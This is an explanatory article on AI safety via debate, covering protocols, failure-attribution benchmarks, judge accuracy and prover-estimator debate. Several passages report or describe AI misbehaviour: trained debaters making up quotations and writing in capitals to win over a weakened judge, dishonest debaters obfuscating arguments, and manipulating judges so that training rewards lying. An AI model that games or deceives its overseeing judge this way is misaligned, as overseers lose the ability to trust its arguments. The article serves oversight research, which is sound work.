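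Halving and pointing should prevent the smaller judge's usual mistake. Their rules fix in advance what follows from the final ruling, so a debater gains nothing from being right about something irrelevant. But if the judge checks the one disputed step wrongly, that error decides the whole debate.

### Models that search by halving on their own

Researchers have also measured how well a model does when it chooses the half without debaters. In these tests, the model reads logs of failed AI agent runs and has to find the step that caused each failure.

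*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known test, Who&When, built from 184 failures of systems in which several agents work together. For each failure, people labelled the earliest mistake whose correction would have led to success. In the halving version, the model reads the log, picks the half it judges to contain the mistake, and repeats the process on that half until it reaches a single step. When GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was given the correct answer to the agents' task, it found the right step in 24.0% of the short logs and 6.9% of the long ones. Picking a step at random would succeed 19.1% and 4.2% of the time. Without the correct answer, GPT-4o's success rate fell to 16.6% on the short logs, which is worse than random, and stayed at 6.9% on the long ones, or about four logs out of 58.

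Newer models do better. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested three recent Chinese models on the same logs. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 220 other failures, with logs that also include what each agent was told. The table compares halving with giving the model the whole log and asking for the step directly.

| Test | Failed runs | Right step by halving | Right step from the whole log |
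|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, short logs, GPT-4o, answer known | 126 | 24.0% | 12.5% |
| Who&When, long logs, GPT-4o, answer known | 58 | 6.9% | 5.3% |
| Who&When, all logs, three 2026 models | 184 | 31.5–37.5% | 14.7–17.9% |
| Chen and colleagues' logs, answer known | 220 | 12.9% | 28.1% |
| Who&When Pro, three 2026 models | 300 | 64.3–70.3% | 68.3–71.7% |

Scores on Who&When Pro are much higher partly because of how its creators made it. *ReCast* (2026) explains that they inserted one error into a successful run and kept the run only if it then failed. The logs are also short, averaging 7.5 steps. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found cues in this test that can reveal the faulty step without real checking.

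Finding a step in the Who&When logs takes about four halvings, so a success rate of 31.5–37.5% corresponds to roughly three correct rulings out of four. At that rate, a million-step search with one ruling per round would succeed about once in 300 attempts. The benchmark for a search of that length with 25% error is about 106 rulings, but it applies only if the errors are independent. Deng and colleagues set the models to always choose the most likely next token, so a model asked the same question again would normally give the same answer.

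The judge's mistakes also seem to depend on where the error is. In one of the systems Chen and colleagues studied, a model that could browse the log found 52% of the errors in the last third of the run but only 8% of those in the first third. Early errors, such as a badly divided task, often cause no visible trouble until much later. A judge who looks for visible trouble will tend to choose the second half in the first round, and asking again won't correct that.

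When a capable model can read the whole log, other methods work better than halving. Deng and colleagues' own method, which traces how later steps use earlier results, found the right step in 48.9–52.7% of the Who&When logs. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) questioned stronger models directly, without halving. Claude Opus 5 found the step in 50.8% of the short logs they used and 35.7% of the long ones. In the basic 2025 comparison, GPT-4o's best results with any method were 25.5% on short logs and 8.8% on long ones.

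Some of the remaining errors may be disagreements about the right answer. The three experts who labelled Who&When spent about 84 hours on it and were unsure of 15–30% of their own labels. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that models score poorly largely because tests accept only one step as correct. Debate has less of this problem because the challenger can win by establishing any wrong step.

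Asking a judge to look for new evidence can help more than asking it to reconsider its verdict. Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, tested judges on 50 failures whose logs had a median length of 286,000 tokens. When asked to reconsider its verdict, Claude Opus 4.8 improved only from 0.471 to 0.479, on a scale where 1 is perfect. When asked to look for evidence it hadn't yet examined, it improved to 0.608. With GPT-5.5, either instruction raised the score from 0.356 to 0.569. On short logs, where the judges had already seen most of the evidence, further questioning often made them abandon correct answers.

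## Steps the judge cannot evaluate in one round

Narrowing a dispute to one step settles it only if the judge can evaluate that step. In the wage study, that step might be the claim that the defender could fairly drop the 212 people with no recorded income. A judge with ten minutes, no training in statistics and no access to the programme's files might do little better than guess. The debaters can try to make the step easier to evaluate, but this takes more rounds, and some steps stay hard whatever they do.

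### Why a step can be too hard

Some steps take longer to check than the round allows. To find out why 212 records have no income, the judge might have to read 212 case files. Any careful person could do this, but at three minutes a file it would take more than ten hours.

Other steps are short but depend on unfamiliar concepts. A judge can read "the incomes are missing at random, given the office" in a few seconds, but to evaluate it, the judge has to know what statisticians mean by "missing at random", which is not what the words suggest.

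A step may also depend on a fact that the judge cannot observe, such as whether the software at one office failed to save incomes in March. The debaters may know, but the judge can rely only on what they say. Barnes and colleagues had a similar problem with a physics question about slinky toy springs. Videos showed clearly what the springs did, but nobody on the project could easily find a convincing explanation. The researchers decided to avoid such questions because they did not expect debate to work when a debater could only say that the evidence pointed one way.

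Finally, an expert may know that a step is wrong without being able to explain why. An economist who has worked with hundreds of datasets might feel that this pattern of missing incomes does not come from a software fault. A reply in the discussion under Barnes and Christiano's post gives the example of someone who has solved many physics problems and feels that one approach will get messy. According to the reply, debate probably works poorly for knowledge that comes from seeing patterns in data.

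### Replacing a hard step with simpler ones

*Expansion* replaces a step that is too hard to judge with a sequence of simpler steps meant to establish it. It suits steps that are too long, and it can also help with unfamiliar concepts, because the simpler steps can include definitions and examples. It cannot supply a fact that the judge has no way to observe, and nobody knows how to expand an intuition that the expert cannot explain.

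In *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, Brown-Cohen and Irving add hard steps to their model of debate. They still model human judgement as an oracle, but it can now answer "I don't know" as well as yes or no. A second oracle represents what the debaters can work out with shortcuts they learned in training. It gives the same answer as the person whenever the person has one, and it also answers some questions that the person cannot. Brown-Cohen and Irving assume that a known procedure can break each of these harder questions into a longer series of questions that a person can answer.

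They also give a reason to think such a breakdown exists. Human judgement and an AI system's reasoning are both computations, and many computer scientists believe that any realistic computer can imitate any other with at most a polynomial slowdown, so T steps might become T² or T³ but not 2^T. However, even T² is a million for an argument of 1,000 steps. The economist would also still have to find the breakdown, so knowing that it exists is little help.

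The two-level protocol applies the pointing protocol twice:

1. The defender writes out its argument in steps that the debaters can evaluate.
2. The challenger names one step that it says is wrong.
3. The defender writes out an expansion of that step.
4. The challenger names one step in the expansion.
5. The judge rules on that step. The defender wins if it is right, and otherwise the challenger wins.

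The defender might write that all 212 people came from two offices, that the software there failed to save any incomes between March and May, that people who joined in those months had earned about as much as everyone else, and that dropping the 212 should therefore barely change the average. The challenger disputes the claim about the software, because three files from April do contain an income. The judge opens one of the three and rules for the challenger. An untrained person can do this in a minute if the organisers provide access to the files.

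With more levels, the defender expands the disputed step and the challenger names a step in the expansion. They repeat this until a person can evaluate every step in the latest expansion, and the judge still makes only one ruling.

### What expansion costs

Suppose the main argument has 1,000 steps and each expands into 1,000 simpler ones. The full argument would have a million steps, but the defender writes only the main argument and the one disputed expansion, 2,000 steps in total. Pointing once in the main argument and once in the expansion locates the faulty step. Halving takes ten rounds in the main argument and ten in the expansion, the same 20 rounds as halving the million steps directly.

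If each of the simpler steps also expands into 1,000, the full argument has a billion steps and the defender writes 3,000.

| Levels | Steps in the full argument | Steps written | Pointings | Halvings | Rulings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 million | 2,000 | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 billion | 3,000 | 3 | 30 | 1 |

Expansion therefore makes it possible to point to a step in some arguments that are too long to write out. At 50 tokens a step, writing out a billion steps would take 50 billion tokens, about eight times what Claude produced during the first Fermat run, while the three-level version takes 150,000 tokens.

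These savings depend on the challenger knowing which step of the main argument to name before anyone has written the expansions. Brown-Cohen and Irving show that even the two-level protocol fails when neither debater can tell which step to name.

### Whether the simpler steps establish the hard one

A dishonest defender can expand a false step into substeps that are all true. It might write that the 212 people are only 3% of the participants, that published studies often drop incomplete records, and that all the remaining records are complete. Each claim could be true, but none shows that the missing people resemble the rest. A challenger who is only allowed to name a false claim would lose, because there would be none to name.

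In the formal protocol, everyone knows the procedure for expanding a hard step into simpler ones and assumes that the simpler steps establish the hard one. If the defender departs from the procedure, the challenger can point to the error. When the argument is in prose, the defender makes up the expansion, so the challenger must also be able to dispute whether the simpler steps together establish the hard one.

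To handle such steps, Barnes and Christiano added a question to every round: "given the questions and answers provided in this round, which answer is better?" The challenger can accept all the defender's claims and choose this question instead, so that the next round is about why the claims don't support the conclusion. They worded the question in terms of which answer is better, rather than whether a claim is true, because people can disagree endlessly about how to classify a statement such as "the King of France is bald".

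Adding this question barely changes the number of rounds, because the challenger has 1,001 places to attack instead of 1,000, and finding the disputed one still takes ten halvings. But the judge may have far more to read, since deciding whether 1,000 steps together establish a claim could require reading all of them.

One solution is to require the last step of every expansion to state the original claim and cite the few items it follows from. The challenger can then name that step like any other. Another solution is to keep each expansion short enough for the judge to see all at once. If every claim expands into three others, reaching one of a million steps takes 13 rounds of pointing instead of two. With short expansions, the number of rounds again grows with the logarithm of the argument's length.

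### Stopping the expansion

A debate that allows expansion needs a rule for when to stop. The 2019 rules set a *depth limit*, which falls by one with each new round. When it reaches zero, or when neither debater still contests an objection, the judge decides between the final round's claim and objection, reading earlier rounds only for context. If the limit is too low, the debate stops at a step that is still too hard for the judge to evaluate.

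A dishonest debater can use up the limit on rounds by repeatedly returning to the same question. In an early version of the rules, each debater proposed where the debate should go next and the organisers picked one proposal at random. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could return to the same question whenever its proposal was picked. If it wastes every such round, a dispute that needs 20 useful rounds will take 40 on average. With a limit of 40 rounds, the debate would reach the last step only 56% of the time. A limit of 60 would raise this to 99.7%.

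Barnes and Christiano therefore have both debaters say, after each round, whether they will give up a small part of their score to choose where the debate goes next. If neither will, the debate ends. If only one will, that debater chooses, and if both will, the organisers pick one of them at random. A debater who goes in circles now loses score each time and gains nothing. The amount has to be small, or honest debaters will stop too early. At 1% of the stakes per round, a debater who halved the argument 20 times would give up a fifth of what it could win, but one who pointed to a step twice would give up only 2%.

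Expanding an argument further can also make a dispute harder to judge. Barnes and Christiano drew up trees of claims for honest answers to two physics questions, with a probability from each debater for each claim. When each tree was less than half finished, it had about 30 claims, and the disagreement was spread so thinly that the largest gap on any final claim was between about 100% and 96%. The judge would often have had to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano think is probably unreasonable to expect.

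Claims like these also need a different scoring rule. Suppose something happens 98% of the time. The honest debater says 98% and the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge picks whoever came closer to what happened, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano instead score each debater by the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. The honest debater then scores 0.02 lower 98% of the time and 5.3 higher the other 2%, so its average score is about 0.09 higher.

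### An opponent will look for the worst step

Suppose a judge is right about 99% of ordinary steps but only 60% of hard ones, and 1% of steps are hard. The judge is then right 98.6% of the time on a step picked at random, but a dishonest debater that can steer the dispute to a hard step wins 40% of the time. The protocol's accuracy against a dishonest debater therefore depends on the judge's accuracy on the worst step the debater can steer towards.

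When the defender's argument is correct, a dishonest challenger can steer the dispute to almost any step, either by naming it or by choosing the halves that contain it. An argument of 1,000 steps would contain about ten that the judge cannot evaluate in one round, and the challenger needs to reach only one of them.

A dishonest defender has less freedom, because it needs a hard step where a false claim would lead to its conclusion. It can still choose where to put its error, as in the example of the sixteen sums, so it can pick the step that the judge is worst at evaluating. If the argument contains several errors, though, an honest challenger can choose the one that is easiest to see.

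Making hard steps rarer helps short arguments more than long ones. If one step in 10,000 is hard, an argument of 1,000 steps has no hard steps about 90% of the time, while an argument of a million steps has about 100.

For a single important decision, a 40% chance that the dishonest side wins is too high. It may be tolerable in training, where honesty is still the better strategy because the honest debater wins 60% of the time. Barnes and colleagues note that honest play is optimal as long as the judge prefers it more than half the time against *every* dishonest strategy. If persuasion pushes the judge's accuracy on some step below 50%, training will reward lying about that step.

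*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) suggests how far persuasion can move a judge. In the experiment, 369 people read debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a manipulative style, such as needless jargon, extra length or faulty logic. These styles moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether it was right or wrong. A shift of that size towards the wrong side would take a judge who is right 60% of the time down to about 51%.

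Speaking order had an even larger effect. Participants were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Only 30% of participants correctly identified the side that used a manipulative style, and they were less likely to agree with it.

The true effect may be smaller, because Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the manipulation had changed at least one AI judge's verdict. The debates also concerned whole cases, and rhetoric may have less influence when the dispute is about a single narrow step. But Liu and colleagues told their debaters which styles to use, whereas training can produce such tactics without instructions. In one experiment for *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton and colleagues trained debaters against a deliberately weakened judge, and the challenger learned to make up quotations from the defender's solution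 and write its accusations in capital letters. Even with the normal judge, they had to limit the challenger to 150 words or fewer, because without a limit it wrote at great length and won almost every debate.

### Trials with people in 2019

In the second half of 2019, Barnes and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether people could judge debates on questions they didn't understand. They used short problems from the book *Thinking Physics*, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. One debater argued for the right answer and the other for a wrong one. The target was again more than 90% accuracy within ten minutes.

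At first, the debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text, and workers recruited online judged the debates. Many workers rushed, so the team switched to more capable judges who could question the debaters. The debates still did not work reliably, even when very smart and motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

The dishonest debater could avoid a question by pretending not to understand it and asking one of its own. It could also break the problem down in a misleading way and make claims that were each true but led to the wrong answer. An honest debater that spent its turns attacking this breakdown had fewer left to offer a better one.

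The team then introduced rounds that narrowed the dispute. Each debater had 250 characters to state a position and two to four supporting claims, and another 250 for objections. The next round addressed one disputed objection, so that the judge would eventually rule on a very specific claim. The team usually let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue, which tested the rules against an opponent looking for the worst step.

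Narrowing had made the specific claims short, but they were hard to judge for a different reason: they relied on concepts that the judge did not have. In the iceberg problems, a debater might refer to "the displacement due to the iceberg", which could mean the volume of ice below the waterline or the larger volume of water that the iceberg's weight pushes aside. "The iceberg" might or might not include the air inside it. The right verdict could depend on the meaning, and the debaters had no room to explain it. This problem led the team to cross-examination.

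The trials were meant to find ways that debate fails, so they don't provide an error rate for narrow steps. They show that an hour of a capable person's time is not always enough, and that a judge's abilities need checking in advance. In later trials, Barnes and Christiano accepted only judges who answered all five critical reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. These judges could follow an argument but not simply solve the problem themselves.

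### How able the judge has to be

AI judges make it easier to measure how much ability a judge needs. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) paired five strong models with weaker judges. The strong model solved a programming task or a visual logic puzzle, and the judge had to say whether the answer was correct. In one version, the strong model argued for its answer alone. In the other, a second copy of the model checked the answer and gave the judge its opinion.

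The table shows how much the second copy improved the judge's score, which gives equal weight to recognising correct answers and wrong ones. The last two columns show how often the judge checked the arguments for itself in a sample of its correct verdicts.

| Judge | Task | Tasks the judge could solve | Gain from debate, in points | Checked, without critic | Checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
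| Qwen3.5-35B | code | 65% | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | logic | 13% | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | logic | 29% | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B | code | 59% | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | code | 52% | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

A judge doesn't have to be able to solve a problem to benefit from debate. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only about one puzzle in eight, yet it gained as much as Qwen3.5-35B, which could solve most of its tasks. Elasky and colleagues find that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. With gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-4B, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judges checked less once they had a critic's opinion to summarise. Five pairings are too few to separate the effects of these two conditions from those of general ability. Of the three judges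 of code, only the one best at solving the tasks gained, and its gain fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt.

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe a case from each group. In the first, a program had to build a tree (a branching network) of n points in which a certain sum equalled s. The program rejected a request only if s was below n, but the smallest possible sum is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample inputs and accepted the program. With a critic, it tried n = 3 and s = 3, saw that the smallest possible sum was 5, and rejected the program.

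In the second case, the critic correctly said that a program failed when n = 0. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, made a table of checks but wrongly stated that the program handled n = 0 separately. A judge like this could rule against the honest side even after the debate had correctly narrowed the dispute to one step, because it would not check that step properly.

A model that answers questions well won't necessarily judge debates about them well. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 both started at about 85% accuracy on questions about science and technology. After reading debates, GPT-5.2 rose to 90.4% and Claude Sonnet 4 fell to 78.9%, although the fall was not quite statistically significant. Developers would therefore have to test a judge on the kind of step it will judge.

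### Whether longer debates help a weak judge

If a judge can't decide after one exchange, the debaters could reply to each other again. Arcadia Alignment, a research organisation, tested this in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026). *Best-of-n* means generating n answers and keeping the one the judge scores highest, which quickly indicates what training against that judge would favour. For each of 28 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 answers, 50 critiques of each answer and 20 replies to each critique, which cost about $500 per question. A weaker model acted as judge.

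On programming problems, keeping the answers the judge liked best made the defender win more often but be right less often. Adding a critique reversed the fall in accuracy, and adding a reply raised accuracy further. A reply also helped on logic puzzles, but it lowered accuracy on Lean proofs, where giving the defender more time to think worked better than debate. Using the most effective critiques instead of ordinary ones made no clear difference on any task.

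Other results suggest that a reply helps mainly when the judge is easy to fool and the debaters have learned to fool it. Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. With the weakened judge, training with a critique and a reply produced almost the same accuracy as training with a critique alone did with the normal judge. With the normal judge, the reply made no difference. Elasky and colleagues, who did not train their debaters, found that removing all replies left 94–99% of verdicts unchanged in the three pairings where debate helped.

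In all these experiments, the extra messages were about the same whole answer. Expansion instead uses an extra round to give the judge a smaller question, so these results are only indirect evidence about expansion.

### Comparing the remedies

The remedies for a hard step have different effects on rounds and rulings.

| Remedy | Extra rounds | Rulings | Most useful when |
|---|---|---|---|
| More time | 0 | 1 | the step is long |
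| Tools | 0 | 1 | the judge lacks a fact |
| Several judges | 0 | 1 per judge | errors are independent |
| Expansion | 1 pointing per level, or about 10 halvings for 1,000 simpler steps | 1 | the step is long or uses unfamiliar concepts |

Giving the judge more time is the simplest remedy, but the 2019 trials suggest that it does little for a judge who doesn't know the relevant concepts. Tools can supply missing facts. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) reports that when AI judges looked for improper shortcuts in solutions to scientific problems beyond their own ability, most of their errors were missed shortcuts. It concludes that better judging will require tools and web access. But a tool helps only if the judge asks it the right question, and in the experiment with fictional continents, a few checks made verdicts worse.

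Adding judges works better with people than with models. When Carro and colleagues combined weighted votes from several people, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. No method of combining AI judges produced a significant gain. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that panels made up of one model were typically eight or nine percentage points less accurate than they would have been if their votes were independent.

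Suppose expansion turns a step that the judge gets right 60% of the time into simpler steps that the judge gets right 95% of the time. The dishonest debater's chance of winning falls from 40% to 5%, and the debate needs one extra round of pointing. Majority voting on the original step would need about 65 independent judges to do as well as this single ruling. However, the judge must also be right 95% of the time about whether the simpler steps establish the original one. If the judge is right about that only 60% of the time, the dishonest debater will steer the dispute there and still win 40% of the time.

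### Who loses when the judge cannot decide

Some steps will still be undecided, so the organisers need a default verdict. In the 2019 trials, an argument stood unless the opponent could show a flaw in it. This rule prevents an honest defender from losing because the judge is confused, but it also lets a dishonest one win by hiding its error in a step that nobody can evaluate.

Under the opposite default, the defender loses unless the judge is satisfied, which favours the challenger. In the model of Brown-Cohen and Irving, a defender who writes "yes" where a person would say "I don't know" has made an error, and the challenger wins by naming it. This prevents a defender from winning with a false conclusion by confusing the judge. But a dishonest challenger can defeat a true conclusion by naming any step the judge can't evaluate. If 1% of steps are like this, almost every argument of 1,000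 steps contains at least one.

For training, there is a good case for making the defender lose when the judge can't evaluate a step. This gives the defender a reason to write arguments that the judge can follow, whereas letting it win would reward it for being obscure. Elasky and colleagues point out that accepting a wrong answer teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. The rule harms honest defenders less if they are allowed to expand the disputed step before they lose by default. It still harms them when a step rests on intuition, so a model trained this way might learn not to give correct answers that it can't explain.

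A draw or a coin toss favours whoever would otherwise lose. A debater with a 10% chance of winning can raise it to 50% by confusing the judge. Barnes and colleagues worried that this would lead dishonest debaters to delay or cause confusion. When Kenton and colleagues allowed draws in early experiments, the results were no better than those from training without an opponent, and sometimes worse.

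## Flaws that neither debater can find

Halving locates a wrong step in log2(T) rounds because the challenger knows which half contains it in each round. But a challenger can know that a conclusion is false without knowing where the argument goes wrong. A later, much larger study might find that the job-training programme had no effect on wages, while every step of the original study still looks sound. If the defender can't find the wrong step either, the argument is obfuscated, and the debate will usually end in the wrong verdict.

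### Guessing where the flaw is

Suppose an argument has a million steps, one of which is wrong, and the challenger has no idea which. If each round halves the argument, the challenger has to guess which half contains the error, and it will guess right 20 times in a row in about one debate in a million. In general, the chance is 1/T for an argument of T steps. Splitting the argument into ten parts takes only six rounds, but each guess is right only one time in ten, so the chance is still one in a million. The odds are the same if the challenger names a step at random under the pointing protocol. In almost every debate, the dispute narrows to a sound step, the judge correctly rules that it is sound, and the false conclusion stands.

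A challenger who knows only a little about where the flaw is will rarely find it. Over 20 rounds, a challenger who picks the right half 99% of the time reaches the flaw in 82% of debates. At 90% per round it succeeds in 12% of debates, and at 60% in about one in 27,000.

The judge could check steps at random instead. To have a 95% chance of finding a single wrong step, the judge must check 95% of the steps, or 950,000 in a million-step argument. At five minutes each, that would take about 40 years of full-time work. If more of the steps are wrong, far fewer checks are enough.

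| Wrong steps in a million | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 950,000 |
| 10 | about 259,000 |
| 1,000 | about 2,990 |
| 10,000 (1%) | 299 |

When 1% of steps are wrong, each random check has a 99% chance of missing a flaw, so the chance that 299 checks all miss is 0.99^299, or just under 5%. The same 299 checks would be enough for an argument of a billion steps, because only the share of wrong steps matters. Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust an argument only if a random search would expose its flaws. It would if the argument is short, or if the argument stays correct unless many of its steps are wrong.

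### Hiding one false claim among a million

Barnes and Christiano show how a defender can build an obfuscated argument for a false claim F. They use propositional logic, in which every statement is either true or false, and "A implies F" is false only when A is true and F is false.

The defender picks a statement A that both debaters think is 50% likely to be true, and makes two claims:

- (1) A
- (2) A implies F

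Together they establish F. Since F is false, exactly one of them must be false, but neither debater knows which. To defend these claims, the defender picks two more 50% statements, B and C, and splits each claim again:

- (1.1) B implies A
- (1.2) (B implies A) implies A
- (2.1) C implies (A implies F)
- (2.2) (C implies (A implies F)) implies (A implies F)

Again exactly one claim is false, and each of the four is equally likely to be the false one.

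| A | B | C | False claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | either | true | 2.1 |
| true | either | false | 2.2 |
| false | true | either | 1.1 |
| false | false | either | 1.2 |

The second split defends a claim X with "Y implies X" and "(Y implies X) implies X". If X is true, both of these are true, since anything implies a true statement. If X is false, exactly one of them is false, the first if Y is true and the second if Y is false. After 20 levels of splitting, a false claim has produced 1,048,576 claims, only one of which is false. To find it, the challenger would have to work out at every level which of two claims is false, with even odds for each.

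The form of the split affects how easily random checks can expose a flawed argument. If the defender had supported A with "B" and "B implies A", B could be false even when A was true. False claims would then multiply until they made up about a third of the total, and a handful of random checks would probably find one.

The defender picks a subclaim that sounds like something an honest debater would say, and that is probably true if the defender's answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. In the wage study, the defender might claim that people who joined the programme had earned about as much beforehand as those who did not, and that if so, the programme raised wages. If the programme had no effect, one of these claims is false, because either the two groups were different to begin with or the comparison went wrong in some other way. The defender then supports both claims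 the same way. After enough repetitions, it has either reached a true claim that it can defend or collected enough false assumptions to prove anything.

### The arguments in the physics debates

The problem first appeared in debates between people. Barnes and Christiano write that, as far as they can tell, someone could build an argument of this kind for every physics question they were studying. They published dishonest trees of claims for three questions, about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. They saw no easy way to find the flaw in these trees except to look at every claim. At each early fork, it was unclear which half contained the mistake.

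Honest arguments looked much the same. In the two unfinished honest trees described earlier, each with about 30 claims, the judge would often have needed to be at least 99% sure of a final claim. Another honest tree, for a question about three icebergs, had more than 20 claims when only one branch had reached a claim simple enough to judge. Every claim has to hold, and if a judge is 99% sure of each of 30 independent claims, the chance that all are true is only 74%. To be 90% sure of the whole argument, the judge has to be about 99.65% sure of each claim.

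The judge therefore sees nearly the same debate whether the argument is sound or flawed. A dishonest challenger insists that a sound argument must contain a mistake somewhere, and an honest challenger says the same about a flawed one. Any claim the judge checks will be true if the argument is sound, and almost certainly true even if it is flawed.

Two natural rules for telling honest arguments from ones with hidden flaws work poorly, because both would also make the judge distrust honest arguments. The first is to distrust arguments that differ from the debater's real reasons for its belief, but an honest expert who relies on intuition also has to build a separate argument for a layperson. The second is to distrust long arguments in which every part has to be right, which would include many honest ones.

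The physics trees show that people can write such arguments, but they are weaker evidence that nobody can find the flaws in them. A commenter asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, and the reply was that nobody had tested this systematically. Models may turn out to be better than people at writing obfuscated arguments, or at spotting them.

### Numbers that are hard to factor

The usual example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two secret primes and published as a cryptography challenge. A computer can quickly confirm that the number is not prime without finding either factor. A dishonest defender can still claim that it is prime, and support this with two further claims, that it has no factor below some number X and that it has none above X. The challenger knows that one of these two claims is false, but not which one. If it could always tell, it could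 keep halving the range and find the smaller factor after about 1,024 rounds. If it has to guess each round, its chance of success is about 1 in 10^308.

The example depends on factoring being hard, which is less certain than it was in 2020. In September 2026, an engineer at Anthropic used Claude to help factor an 896-bit RSA number, which took about ten days and thousands of powerful chips. Rumours in late November that an AI lab had broken RSA-2048 did not prove true, according to The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge*. On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic said they had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they did not name the affected systems, so the public can't tell whether factoring has become easier. A fast factoring method would invalidate this example, but the construction in propositional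 logic would still work for any other questions that neither debater can answer.

Barnes and Christiano don't think factoring would be a real problem for debate. The honest argument is a proof that the primality test works, which looks very different from a claim about factors in a vast range of numbers. An honest debater could probably persuade the judge that people who understand the proof would have found any mistake in it by now. The honest and dishonest physics arguments don't differ so obviously.

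*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes how a challenger might also be able to show that the defender is bluffing. The challenger multiplies two primes of its own and asks a fresh copy of the defender whether the product has a factor in a certain range. If the copy confidently says no, the challenger reveals the factor. The paper calls this a *trapdoor* question because whoever wrote it has secret knowledge that gives the answer.

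The trick only works if the challenger can make up questions that look just like the real ones, which isn't always possible. With hash functions, for example, a challenger can easily create the puzzle "find the input that produced this hash" by choosing the input first. But if the puzzle is to find an input whose hash has a rare pattern, as in cryptocurrency mining, the challenger has to do as much work as anyone else. One commenter pointed out that the copy could also say "I don't know". The reply was that this would count against the defender only if the made-up questions were known to be about as hard as the real ones, and that nobody yet knew how to define this usefully.

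### Prover-estimator debate

A newer protocol relieves the challenger of having to find the flaw. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, have the challenger state how likely each claim is to be true, and the defender has to say which of these probabilities is wrong. They call the defender the *prover* and the challenger the *estimator*. The debate runs as follows:

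1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question. The estimator gives the probability that the right answer is yes. The prover earns a small initial reward if its answer matches a random draw with that probability.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into a few subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
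4. The organisers draw one combination at random according to these probabilities and work out whether the current claim would then be true. The prover gains if the result differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction it named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
5. The prover chooses a subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for that subclaim.
6. In the last round, a person rules on one simple claim, and this ruling replaces the random draw.

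In the logic example, an honest estimator gives F a probability of 0%. When the prover offers A and "A implies F", the estimator assigns a 50% chance that only the first is false and a 50% chance that only the second is. F is false in both cases, consistent with the 0%. The prover can dispute A's 50%, but it doesn't know whether A is true, so on average it gains nothing. After the next split, each subclaim has a probability of 75%, then 87.5%, and after 20 splits about 99.9999%. These are reasonable probabilities for a million claims of which one is false, so the prover never finds one it would gain by disputing.

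The estimator has to give probabilities for combinations because the subclaims depend on each other. If it gave only a 50% probability for each and the organisers treated them as independent, both together would seem to have a 25% chance of being true. So would F, and the prover would collect a reward for the inconsistency. Barnes and Christiano met the same problem in 2020 and asked debaters to answer each question assuming that the defender's earlier answers were right. An honest challenger would then give A 50% and "A implies F" 0%.

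A debate with d levels of splitting takes d rounds and ends with one human ruling. If the prover halves a million-step argument each round, d is 20. However, the debate doesn't locate the wrong step, and the final ruling will usually be about a true claim. The protocol only ensures that a prover who argues for a false conclusion does worse on average. It is meant for training over many debates and can't be relied on to settle a single dispute.

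### What the theorem guarantees

The guarantees depend on how sensitive the argument is to small errors. A split of a claim into subclaims is *ρ-stable* if the claim has at most a ρ × ε chance of being judged wrongly whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance, however the errors are correlated. When ρ is small, errors in the subclaims have little effect on the judgment of the claim.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of published studies find effective. If there are 300 studies, 200 are favourable, and they remain a majority until 50 of them turn out to be flawed. Fifty is a quarter of the 200, so ρ is 4. If each study has a 1% chance of being overturned, the majority has at most a 4% chance of changing. If the claim instead required all 300 studies to be right, ρ would be 300, and the same 1% chance of error in each study could overturn the claim completely.

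If an honest prover can answer every subclaim it produces, and its argument is ρ-stable at every point the debate might reach, its average payoff is at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on all but a small share of questions. This holds even against an estimator with unlimited computing power. Rewards grow by a factor of ρ each round, so an estimator that lies for several rounds and then becomes accurate loses more at that point than it had gained.

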